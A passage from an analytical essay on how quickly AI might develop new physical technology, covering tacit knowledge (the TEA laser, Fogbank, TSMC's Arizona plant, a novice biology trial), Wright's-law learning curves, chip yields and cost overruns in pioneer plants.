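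Later evidence is mixed. In the oil and gas industry, about 88 per cent of investment projects could have been both faster and cheaper, while for the other 12 per cent, going faster would have cost more. AI could therefore speed up many projects through better planning alone. In software, hiring more people saves little time. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, based on the company's own project data, reports that large teams put in about seven times as much effort as small ones but took 8.9 months instead of 9.1. Coordination problems probably explain much of this, and Trammell noted that AI might not have them.

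Once a project is well run, the cost of going faster rises more and more steeply as the schedule approaches the shortest possible time. A formula with this shape is

C = V × exp[φ / (t/m − 1)]

where C is the cost, V the cost without any hurry, t the planned time, m the shortest possible time, and φ (phi) a number that sets how steep the curve is. Suppose that m is two years and φ is 0.5:

| Planned time | Cost compared with no hurry |
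|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.3 times |
| 4 years | 1.6 times |
| 3 years | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 years | 7.4 times |
| 2.2 years | 148 times |

If AI made all the work a hundred times cheaper but left the shortest possible time unchanged, a company that could previously afford to finish in three years could finish in just under 2.2. To finish in three months, it would have to shorten the slowest chain of steps, for instance by testing a smaller part or finding a reaction that needs less time in the furnace.

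## Skills that are not written down

A laboratory can have the design, equipment and materials for a device and still fail to make it, because the people who succeed know things that are not in their papers and manuals. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An AI that had read everything published would still lack some of this knowledge, and would have to get it from experts or by practice.

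Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the turn that just balances the bicycle has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is 29 metres, and at twice the speed it is four times as large. Few cyclists know this formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off.

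### Why knowledge stays unspoken

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which usually occur together.

Collins thinks people can easily put *relational* tacit knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time. An expert may leave it unsaid to keep a secret, or may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. An AI would lack this knowledge at first, like any newcomer, but it could question hundreds of experts and compare recordings of their work with the manuals. Copies of the same AI could also exchange their complete records, so much less would go unsaid between them. Secrets would be harder to get, since a company that guards its methods has no reason to let an outsider's AI watch.

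*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell this out too, and that it seems mysterious only because of how human bodies work. On the Moon a bicycle would topple more slowly, so a rider might have time to follow written instructions. A robot has a different body, so it needs a different skill. In 2005 the Japanese company Murata showed a robot that rides a bicycle with the help of a spinning disc in its chest. Skills that depend on touch are harder. A human fingertip has more than 200 touch-sensitive nerve fibres per square centimetre, and a video of an expert's hands doesn't show how hard they press.

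*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living in it. Collins sees no way to make it explicit with anything like today's science. In his example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable. The publisher's summary of his book, on Chicago Reference, gives the rules of language as another example. Language models have done better here than one might have expected, since they write fluently although nobody wrote down all the rules for them. Collins also argues that machines don't have knowledge at all, because they don't share people's social life. Whether he is right matters little for a solar collector in orbit, because a meter can show whether the collector works.

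### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Collins came to the subject in the early 1970s by studying British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type in which an electric discharge passes through gas at ordinary air pressure. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. Those that got one working had all been in personal contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, and even they often failed at first. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never built one didn't help.

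Nobody realised at first that the wire connecting the capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short. Current builds up more slowly in a long wire, and a slow discharge tends to collapse into a spark instead of filling the gas evenly. Scientists who copied a working laser part by part made the wire short without knowing why. Circuit diagrams don't show the length of a wire, so those who arranged the parts in their own way could easily make it too long.

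The laser case is good evidence that papers leave out important things, but weaker evidence that an AI could not work them out. Collins now thinks that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words. Physicists already understood why a long wire slows the current, so an AI that simulated the whole apparatus, including the shape and position of every part, might well have found the problem before anyone built anything.

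### Nuclear weapons and Fogbank

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, based on interviews with designers at the US weapons laboratories, that designing nuclear weapons relies on judgement that people acquire over years of practice and pass on in person. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing, the skill would fade, and their successors would have to reinvent part of it even if they had all the old documents. The argument depends on people retiring and dying. An AI that had learned such a skill could keep it for as long as someone kept its files, although it might still need practice when materials or equipment changed.

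The United States has had to relearn a skill of this sort. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2000 officials planned to make it for the first time since the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant.

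The agency knew about the problem and planned two years for relearning the process in a new plant. But the plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency discovered that its final batches were faulty. An emergency effort to fix them failed. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The trouble with Fogbank cost $69 million, of which only $22 million was spent on solving the production problems and the rest on developing a substitute and keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

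People disagree about what went wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management and denies that the audit shows a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis. GAO's findings partly support both views, since the warhead and the new plant were late by almost the same amount of time. But even if the plant opened on time, the agency expected to need two years of practice to make something it had made before.

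TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret* recounts Los Alamos's 2009 explanation for the faulty batches. The new process made a purer material than the old one, and an impurity in the old material turned out to be essential. The original workers had apparently never needed to know this, so they could not have told anyone. Filming them at work wouldn't have revealed it either. Detailed chemical measurements of the old batches might have revealed it, and an AI could compare far more measurements than people usually do.

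Better computer models also offered a way to do without the lost skill. According to GAO, the models available in 2000 could not show convincingly that a substitute would behave like Fogbank. By 2007 they had improved, and the National Nuclear Security Administration started to develop a substitute.

### Moving chipmaking to Arizona

Factories that make advanced chips are a more typical test, because companies regularly try to reproduce them elsewhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, announced in 2020 that it would build plants in the United States. It planned to start full production at the first, in Arizona, in 2024. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that in July 2023 the company postponed this to 2025 and was short of people who could install the equipment. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to train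 local workers, and Quartz cited a report that more than 500 would go.

The transfer then went quickly. The plant made its first trial wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, in April 2024. By October, its *yield*, the share of chips that work, was about 4 percentage points higher in early production than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to the head of TSMC's US division, cited in Hawkins (2024), *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan's in win for U.S. push*. A few months later, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was more cautious, saying that the plant had entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024 with a yield comparable to Taiwan's, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips*. Despite the announced delay, the plant started production in the year that TSMC had originally planned.

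Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the plant was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. In December, AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gave the plant's output for Apple alone.

A few hundred experienced people were apparently enough for TSMC to move one of the world's most complicated manufacturing processes to a new continent. But TSMC had already been using the process in Taiwan for about two years, and it could send the machines, recipes and people together. Chipmakers also deliberately copy details that nobody can show are important. Intel calls its version of this policy "Copy Exactly".

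Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan because a fast increase in production needs "tight integration with R&D operations". Chips of the 3-nanometre generation went into production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, and the second Arizona plant will start making them in the second half of 2027. Business decisions and construction account for some of the delay, but Wei's explanation suggests that a process is hardest to move while engineers are still working out how to run it, as they would be at first with a wholly new technology.

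### A trial with 153 beginners

If unwritten skill is a serious obstacle, an AI whose knowledge of biology comes from text should be of limited help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this so far, a randomised trial. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

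The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone, for four hours a day, on five tasks that represented parts of a complex virology procedure. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

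Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and practised forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

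Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a benefit as large as a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Some details support the idea that text is a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show what to do. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

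But tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. Growing cells, which experts had considered hard to learn without a teacher, turned out to be easier than expected even without AI. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People write down which materials to use, so better models could correct that mistake without laboratory experience. Beginners may also have been unable to tell good advice from bad, which would be less of a problem for trained scientists.

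### Recording a skill and copying it

Trial participants who had AI needed to describe their problems to it or send it pictures, and 40 per cent of them never sent a picture. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes a scenario with much closer supervision, in which manual workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one as they worked. Forethought guesses that this supervision, together with better management and more manual workers, could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would gradually take over afterwards. The plan depends mainly on the quality of the AI's advice and on having enough copies of the AI to watch everyone.

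An AI that watched hundreds of workers through cameras and gave advice would deal with much of the relational knowledge, since it could notice habits that none of them had thought to mention. It might have noticed, for example, that every successful laser had a short wire. Its advice would do less for skills that depend on touch, because people still have to practise them, just as a tennis player does even when a coach can see exactly what is wrong with a stroke.

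Robots would remove the need to teach each worker separately. Suppose 500 experts can each train two newcomers a year, and everyone they train then teaches at the same rate. The number of experts would triple every year and pass 100,000 after five years. A robot's skill is a file, so 100,000 robots of the same type could each receive a copy almost immediately. The limit would then be the number of robots, and Forethought expects that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years even after the design was perfected.

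Skills can also carry over between different robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind and academic laboratories pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot. A program trained on this collection succeeded about 50 per cent more often, on average, than the programs that laboratories had developed for their own robots. In September 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot could do tasks that only a two-armed tabletop robot had practised. These were mostly everyday tasks such as picking things up and putting them away, so they are weak evidence about work that must be precise to thousandths of a millimetre.

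Learning a physical skill can take an enormous amount of practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube by giving its control program about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. The real hand then solved moderately scrambled cubes in 60 per cent of attempts and the most difficult ones in 20 per cent. Many simulated hands can practise at once, and much faster than real ones. Simulation works well for rigid objects such as a cube but is less reliable for soft or sticky materials, whose behaviour is harder to calculate.

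The self-building laboratories of Aspuru-Guzik's group are closer to the work of developing a new technology. Other laboratories could copy the procedures the AI agents learned there, but two machines of the same model are never quite identical, so a copied movement may need correcting on each one. The agents needed a person to judge the depth of a needle, though a force sensor might have been enough.

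All these methods of copying require a person or machine that already has the skill. In chipmaking, TSMC had thousands of experienced people to learn from. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so an AI would have no expert to watch, and its robots would have to develop the technique by trial and error on real instruments. The first success might take years, even if every other robot could have the skill the next day.

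## How manufacturing improves with practice

The first working unit of a new product usually costs far more than later ones. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of a model of aeroplane fell as a plant built more of them, and researchers have since found similar *learning curves* for many other products. If costs fall because people gain information, AI might make a new device cheap much sooner than past experience suggests. AI would help less if costs fall because companies build bigger factories and better machines.

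### Wright's law

Wright's law gives the cost of the nth unit as

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and n is the cumulative output, meaning the number of units made so far. The exponent b sets how steeply costs fall. Every doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the saving per doubling, called the *learning rate*, is 1 − 2^(−b). Engineers also apply the formula to products that nobody sells yet. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate future costs of magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

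Suppose that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, which makes b about 0.32. A hundredfold fall then takes 20.6 doublings, or about 1.6 million units. This would take about 21 years if cumulative output doubled every year, and less than two years if it doubled every month.

Doubling cumulative output every month would be hard for a factory. In the last month it would have to make about 800,000 units, as many as in all the earlier months together. If the first unit costs $1 million and the last costs $10,000, all 1.6 million together cost about $24 billion. If the first unit costs $1 billion and costs fall at the same rate, the total is about $24 trillion. Small, cheap products can therefore move down the learning curve much faster than large ones.

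Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* that many technologies spread slowly at first, then rapidly, and then level off.

### How well the law predicts costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with other formulas on data from 62 technologies, including beer and transistors. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. A formula that used only each year's output, as if costs fell purely because of large-scale production, did worse over short periods.

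Forecast errors grow with time. Nagy and colleagues applied the Moore's law formula to data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Learning rates differ enormously between products. The figures below follow from exponents that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated in a later test on 51 technologies:

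| Product | Fall in cost per doubling | Growth in cumulative output needed for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 230-fold |
| Memory chips | 38% | 870-fold |
| Solar panels | 23% | 180,000-fold |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 5 billion-fold |
| Wind turbines | 5% | more than 10²⁸-fold |

Cumulative output of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years in these data, so a hundredfold fall in cost took almost four decades. A high learning rate doesn't guarantee fast progress. Milk's learning rate is more than 80 per cent by this method, but its cumulative output takes about a century to double. The milk figure also depends heavily on a guess about how much milk farmers produced before records began.

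The database probably makes learning look more common than it is. It draws on curves that researchers had already published, and Lafond and colleagues started with a list that included only technologies that had improved significantly. Our World in Data writes that most technologies, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not follow Wright's law. For robots, Forethought found only an investment firm's estimate, without the raw data.

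Costs can even rise as companies build more. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of building more units from that of building larger ones. Doubling the size of offshore wind turbines cut the cost per kilowatt by almost half, but doubling their number raised it by 28 per cent because developers had used up the shallow sites near the coast and had to build in deeper water. On land, doubling the number of turbines cut the cost by 4.7 per cent and doubling their size cut it by 13.5 per cent, so most of the apparent learning in wind power comes from larger turbines.

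Making a design larger too quickly can cancel the savings. Pratama and colleagues estimate that coal plants incurred a 39 per cent cost penalty because builders increased their size faster than experience allowed. Going straight from a prototype to a giant plant could carry the same risk.

The parts of a project can also have different learning rates. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) explains that a better way to make battery packs lowers costs wherever people use the packs, whereas installation costs depend more on local workers, permits and competition. Rooftop solar's non-equipment costs are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia. AI could spread installation skills between countries almost at once, but it would still have to deal with each country's permits.

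### Practice or the passage of time

Suppose a factory's cumulative output doubles every year and its costs fall by 20 per cent a year. The costs may be falling because of practice, or because of progress elsewhere, such as better machine tools, that would have come anyway. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply different results if the factory starts doubling its cumulative output every month. Costs would then fall by 93 per cent over the next year if practice is the reason, but by only 20 per cent if the reason is progress elsewhere.

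Nagy and colleagues could not settle this, because the output of almost all their technologies grew at a fairly steady rate. Lower prices can also cause higher output, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The Second World War offers a better test because military needs determined most orders, and output rose steeply and later fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) compiles American production records from the war. One example is an armoured car that Ford began building in May 1943. Production peaked that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. This suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

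Across ships, aircraft and vehicles, a steady trend over time explained about a third of the fall in working hours per unit, and experience explained the rest. For more than 500 military products, the time trend explained 60 per cent of the fall in costs, and each doubling of experience cut costs by only about 4 per cent. In a third dataset, the time trend explained 54 per cent of the fall in contract prices, but this result is less reliable because the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers allowed each branch of the military its own trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered about equally.

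If practice and outside progress each account for half of the factory's 20 per cent yearly fall, doubling output every month would bring a hundredfold fall in about three years. It would take 1.7 years if practice accounted for all of the yearly fall, and 21 years if it accounted for none. AI might also speed up outside progress, for instance by designing better machine tools.

### What the wartime factories did

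Even the improvement attributed to experience may have little to do with practice. American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during World War II. The first took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall in working hours per ship to learning. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the improvement came from adding equipment, according to a study of wartime production by Lafond and colleagues.

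American aircraft factories changed how they worked during the Second World War. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, studied 61 of them, using shifts in military strategy to separate the effect of orders from that of good management, because the government tended to send orders to plants that were already improving. For each extra 1 per cent of demand, productivity in the average plant rose by about a third of a per cent. Plants that started the war close to full capacity improved 60 to 100 per cent more than the others.

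Those plants had the most to gain from changing their methods. They moved from building aircraft almost by hand to production lines with interchangeable parts, gave more work to subcontractors, and tried to reduce absenteeism. An AI could have planned most of this before the first aircraft was finished, without waiting for many orders. But it would still have needed machines accurate enough to make interchangeable parts.

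### Forgetting

Companies can also lose what they have learned. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, recounts a 1990 estimate by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple that Liberty shipyards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge every month. At 20 per cent a month, a yard would lose half its knowledge in about three months. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records from the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards built, and found much slower forgetting, and possibly none.

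Forgetting does seem to happen elsewhere. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found that skills decayed substantially in ambulance companies. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that forgetting affected the quality gains from 2,732 improvement projects at a car maker's suppliers.

An AI that kept complete records would avoid much of this forgetting, but the benefit would be small when production grows fast. If production doubles every month, seven eighths of all units are less than three months old, so little of the factory's experience is old. Even if the factory lost 20 per cent of its accumulated experience each month, its costs would be only about 6 per cent higher at a learning rate of 20 per cent. Forgetting does more damage when production stops for years, as it did with Fogbank.

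### Yield in chip factories

A speck of dust or a break in a tiny wire can ruin a chip. If such defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A has AD of them on average. The chance that it has none, which is the yield, is

yield = e^(−AD)

The largest chips for AI data centres measure about eight square centimetres, and they need a much cleaner process than small ones:

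| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% |

Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips unharmed than the formula predicts.

Inspection machines find defects by photographing wafers after important steps and comparing neighbouring chips, which should look identical. Electrical tests later show which chips fail, and their position on the wafer gives a clue to the cause. A long scratch suggests that something touched the wafer. A fault that appears at the same place in every copy of the pattern suggests a flaw in the mask, the stencil that carries the pattern. Engineers look up which machines the bad wafers have in common, and they may cut a faulty chip open and examine it with an electron microscope. They then try a correction on part of a batch and compare those wafers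 with the rest.

An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and can spend three months in the factory. Engineers who waited for finished chips would get only about four rounds of correction a year. They instead run just the few steps they suspect on a test wafer when they can, and this may take days. AI could probably diagnose faults faster and choose better tests, but checking a fix for a problem that shows up only in finished chips would still take months.

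### Learning more from each unit

Suppose that improvement depends entirely on information, and that AI, with more sensors and better analysis, gets 100 times as much from each unit as people do. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, it could then cut costs a hundredfold after about 16,000 units instead of 1.6 million. That saves 6.6 of the 20.6 doublings of cumulative output, so if each doubling takes a year, the reduction takes 14 years instead of 21.

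AI would save slightly more if it raised the learning rate from 20 to 30 per cent, which would cut the number of doublings to 13. In a 2011 model by McNerney and colleagues, engineers improve a product by trial and error, and progress is slower when the parts depend on each other more, because a change that improves one part often makes another worse. An AI that could predict these side effects would waste fewer attempts, which might raise the learning rate.

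In 2023 the chip-equipment maker Lam Research compared what it cost people and algorithms to tune a simulated etching process, with a realistic price for every test. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms, which started with no knowledge of the physics, beat that cost in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. But when the engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the cost fell by about half. Today's AI models contain a lot of physics knowledge, so they could probably do much of the engineer's work too.

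Simulation can also save time before a factory starts production. BMW reported in 2025 that it could use a virtual copy of a factory to check in three days whether a new car would fit through the production line without hitting anything. This had taken almost four weeks on the real line. The company expected its virtual factories to cut the cost of planning production by up to 30 per cent. These savings are in preparation, and costs could still fall at the same rate once production begins.

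*Why learning curves matter (and how to architect for them)*, a newsletter post, argues that no simulation can replace the experience of making millions of chips. It offers no measurements, but the argument has some merit for rare faults. If a fault occurs in one chip in a million, a factory has to make about three million chips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Better sensors might catch a warning sign, such as a wire that is slightly too thin, after far fewer chips had been made, but someone would have to know that thin wires lead to the fault.

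Information about defects also explains only a small part of the steepest learning curve. For a one-square-centimetre chip, raising the yield from 37 to 100 per cent makes each working chip at most 2.7 times cheaper. Over the 38 years in Lafond and colleagues' data, transistors became roughly a hundred million times cheaper. Most of that drop came from fitting more transistors onto each wafer, which took many generations of new machines. The latest machines, which print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, went into mass production in 2019, more than 30 years after the first experiments. AI might have shortened the design work considerably, but engineers also had to build and test a series of prototypes, with mirrors polished to a fraction of a nanometre.

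## Cost overruns and delays in first-of-a-kind engineering projects

Engineers often have their worst trouble before the first unit works, which is the point where a learning curve begins. A *first-of-a-kind project* builds a plant or machine that relies on technology never before used at that scale. Such projects usually cost more and take longer than planned, and many work poorly at first. A superintelligence could prevent most of these problems if bad planning causes them, but far fewer if they appear only when people build and run the plant or machine.

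### RAND's study of pioneer plants

The most detailed evidence comes from an old study that the research organisation RAND did for the US Department of Energy. In the late 1970s the US government was considering subsidies for plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and it wanted to know how far to trust the cost estimates. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) analysed 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in the United States and Canada, most of which used some new technology. The data came from the confidential records of 34 companies.

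They measured each estimate by its *cost-growth ratio*, the estimated cost divided by the actual cost. A ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice its estimate. Before comparing the two figures, they removed the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to build a larger or smaller plant.

| When the company made the estimate | Error that engineers expected | Average ratio | Number of estimates |
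|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | ±40% | 0.49 | 7 |
| Before the project was fully defined | ±30% | 0.62 | 18 |
| After project definition | ±20% | 0.78 | 30 |
| During detailed engineering | ±10% | 0.83 | 27 |
| With engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 0.93 | 24 |

On average, the estimates were too low at every stage, although engineers had expected their errors to go in both directions. The figure for the earliest stage is uncertain because it comes from only seven estimates. All outside causes together, including the inflation and regulation that companies often blamed, accounted for only about a quarter of the shortfall.

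### A formula for the error

Merrow and colleagues then looked for a formula that would predict the ratio from things a company could know early on. The one that fitted best was

ratio = 1.12196 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137S + 0.00111C − kD

The letters stand for the following:

- **N** is the percentage of the estimated cost that pays for technology nobody has used commercially.
- **I** is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble impurities caused during development.
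- **S** is the number of linked steps in the process. A plant with more steps gives the estimator more to overlook.
- **C** is the percentage of three checklist items that the estimate includes. The items are land, the initial stock of parts and materials, and the cost of staff before the plant opens. They probably indicate how detailed the whole estimate is.
- **D** shows how well the company has defined the project, from 2 (completely) to 8 (not at all). It combines the progress of the engineering with what the company knows about the site, such as its soil and its environmental rules.
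- **k** is 0.06361 while the process is still in research and development, and 0.04011 once it has worked at or near commercial scale.

The formula accounts for 83 per cent of the variation among 106 estimates (R² = 0.83), and its typical error is about 0.08.

Suppose that new technology makes up 60 per cent of a plant's estimated cost, the impurity score is 4, and the process has eight steps. The estimate includes one of the three checklist items, the definition score is 6, and the process is still in research and development. The ratio is then

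1.122 − 0.178 − 0.085 − 0.091 + 0.037 − 0.382 = 0.42

so the plant would cost about 2.4 times its estimate. With perfect project definition, a score of 2, the last term shrinks to 0.127. The ratio rises to 0.68, and the plant would cost 1.5 times its estimate.

If this plant ends up costing $1 billion, the original estimate was about $420 million, or $580 million too low. Perfect project definition would have raised the estimate by $260 million, to about $680 million. If the process had also already worked near commercial scale, the estimate would have been about $50 million higher still. The terms for new technology and impurities account for almost all of the remaining $280 million.

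The formula predicts the error in a cost estimate, so a company with a perfect estimate might still have to spend the full $1 billion. But knowing the cost early would let it choose a cheaper design or drop the project before spending much.

The numbers in the example are also less certain than they look. No project in the data reached a definition score of 2 while its process was still in research and development, so the figure of 0.68 is an extrapolation. The 106 estimates come from only 40 plants, all more than 45 years old. RAND's researchers chose the variables after trying many others, which usually makes a formula fit its own data better than new data. Engineers gave the impurity scores after their plants were finished, when they knew what had gone wrong.

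### What people find out by building

A superintelligence would probably have foreseen some of the costs that come with new technology. Merrow and colleagues remark that unforeseen problems often look obvious afterwards, and that someone may have described the troublesome substance years earlier. An AI that had read the whole literature would be much less likely to miss such a warning. This advantage depends on how well the AI thinks and on having enough copies of it to check every part of the design.

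Some problems, such as the slow build-up of impurities, are harder to foresee. Many plants recycle the liquid left after a reaction. If a plant recycles 99 per cent of it, and a side reaction adds one part per million of an impurity on each pass, the liquid will contain about 10 parts per million after ten passes, which may be harmless. If the plant keeps running, the level approaches 100, which may be enough to corrode a pipe. An AI that knew about the side reaction could calculate this instantly. If nobody knew about it, someone would have to run the process long enough to notice the build-up, or measure the liquid with a very sensitive instrument.

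A finished plant may also produce less than its designers promised. Companies usually assume that a plant will run at 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants for which RAND had production figures, 22 were still below 85 per cent in months 7 to 12 after start-up. The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94 per cent of capacity, compared with 66 per cent for the others.

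New plants tended to produce more when more of the numbers in their *heat and mass balances* came from earlier plants. These are the equations that track the energy and material going in and out of each step, and engineers need them to choose the size of every pump, pipe and reactor. Engineers can take the numbers from an earlier plant or calculate them from theory. The share taken from earlier plants had a correlation of +0.76 with the new plant's output, where +1 would be a perfect match. This was the strongest correlation of any measure of new technology that RAND tried.

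Having fewer new steps would not fully explain why these plants did well. The two measures were only weakly related, and together they explained 80 per cent of the variation in output, compared with about 45 per cent for the number of new steps alone. Merrow and colleagues suggest that the position of a new step matters. If only the last of ten steps is new, designers can use old data for the first nine, but if the first is new, they have to guess what it will send to all the others.

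Theory was least reliable for solids. The 15 plants that mainly processed solid materials averaged 49 per cent of capacity, compared with 84 per cent for those that handled liquids and gases. Powders clog, stick and wear away equipment in ways that engineers in the 1970s could hardly calculate. Simulations have improved enormously since then, so the correlation between solids and low output might be weaker today, and a superintelligence would improve the simulations further. A designer would still need to measure the actual powder, since its behaviour depends on factors such as moisture and grain shape.

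RAND found no link between building a pilot plant and getting a better result, although gaps in the data made this hard to test. It advised that a demonstration plant should use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant. This suggests that small, fast experiments would not settle every question.

### Newer and larger databases

Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues at Boston University collected data on 662 energy projects built between 1936 and 2024 in 83 countries. More than 60 per cent of the projects went over budget, according to Hurley's summary of the 2025 study for the university. The average project cost 40 per cent more than expected and took almost two years longer. Nuclear plants had the largest average cost overrun, at 102.5 per cent, or a cost-growth ratio (estimated cost divided by actual cost) of 0.49. Solar farms and power lines often finished early or under budget.

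The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has an even larger collection. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner draw on more than 16,000 projects, from kitchens to Olympic Games. Only 8.5 per cent of the projects met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. The averages hide a lot of variation, because some kinds of project occasionally go disastrously wrong:

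| Type of project | Average overrun | Share with an overrun of at least 50% | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |

Flyvbjerg recommends *reference class forecasting*, predicting a project's cost from what happened to similar projects rather than from its own plan. An AI could do this easily, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar to a first-of-a-kind project. A forecaster could compare a molecular assembler to a chip factory, a new drug or a particle accelerator, and each comparison would give a very different estimate.

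Flyvbjerg's critics object to both how he measures cost overruns and how he explains them. In a 2002 paper on 258 transport projects, he and two colleagues argued that planners mostly underestimate costs on purpose, to get their projects approved. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in 2018 that cost figures can't show what planners intended. They also objected to measuring overruns against the estimate at the time of the decision to build, since a project may change a great deal after that. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues defended using this estimate because people rely on it when they decide. Outside researchers can't easily settle the dispute because his full database is not public.

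The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured against. In RAND's data, plants cost about twice as much as the earliest estimates but only about 8 per cent more than the latest ones. Changes in a plant's size or products can't be the main explanation for the overruns at those plants, because RAND had removed the effect of such changes and most of the underestimation remained.

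RAND's results offer less support for the charge of lying, because missing information explained most of the differences between estimates. But the researchers left out cases in which managers sent an estimate back because it was too high. The reduced estimates were usually even further from the actual cost than the originals.

### Why solar farms and nuclear plants differ

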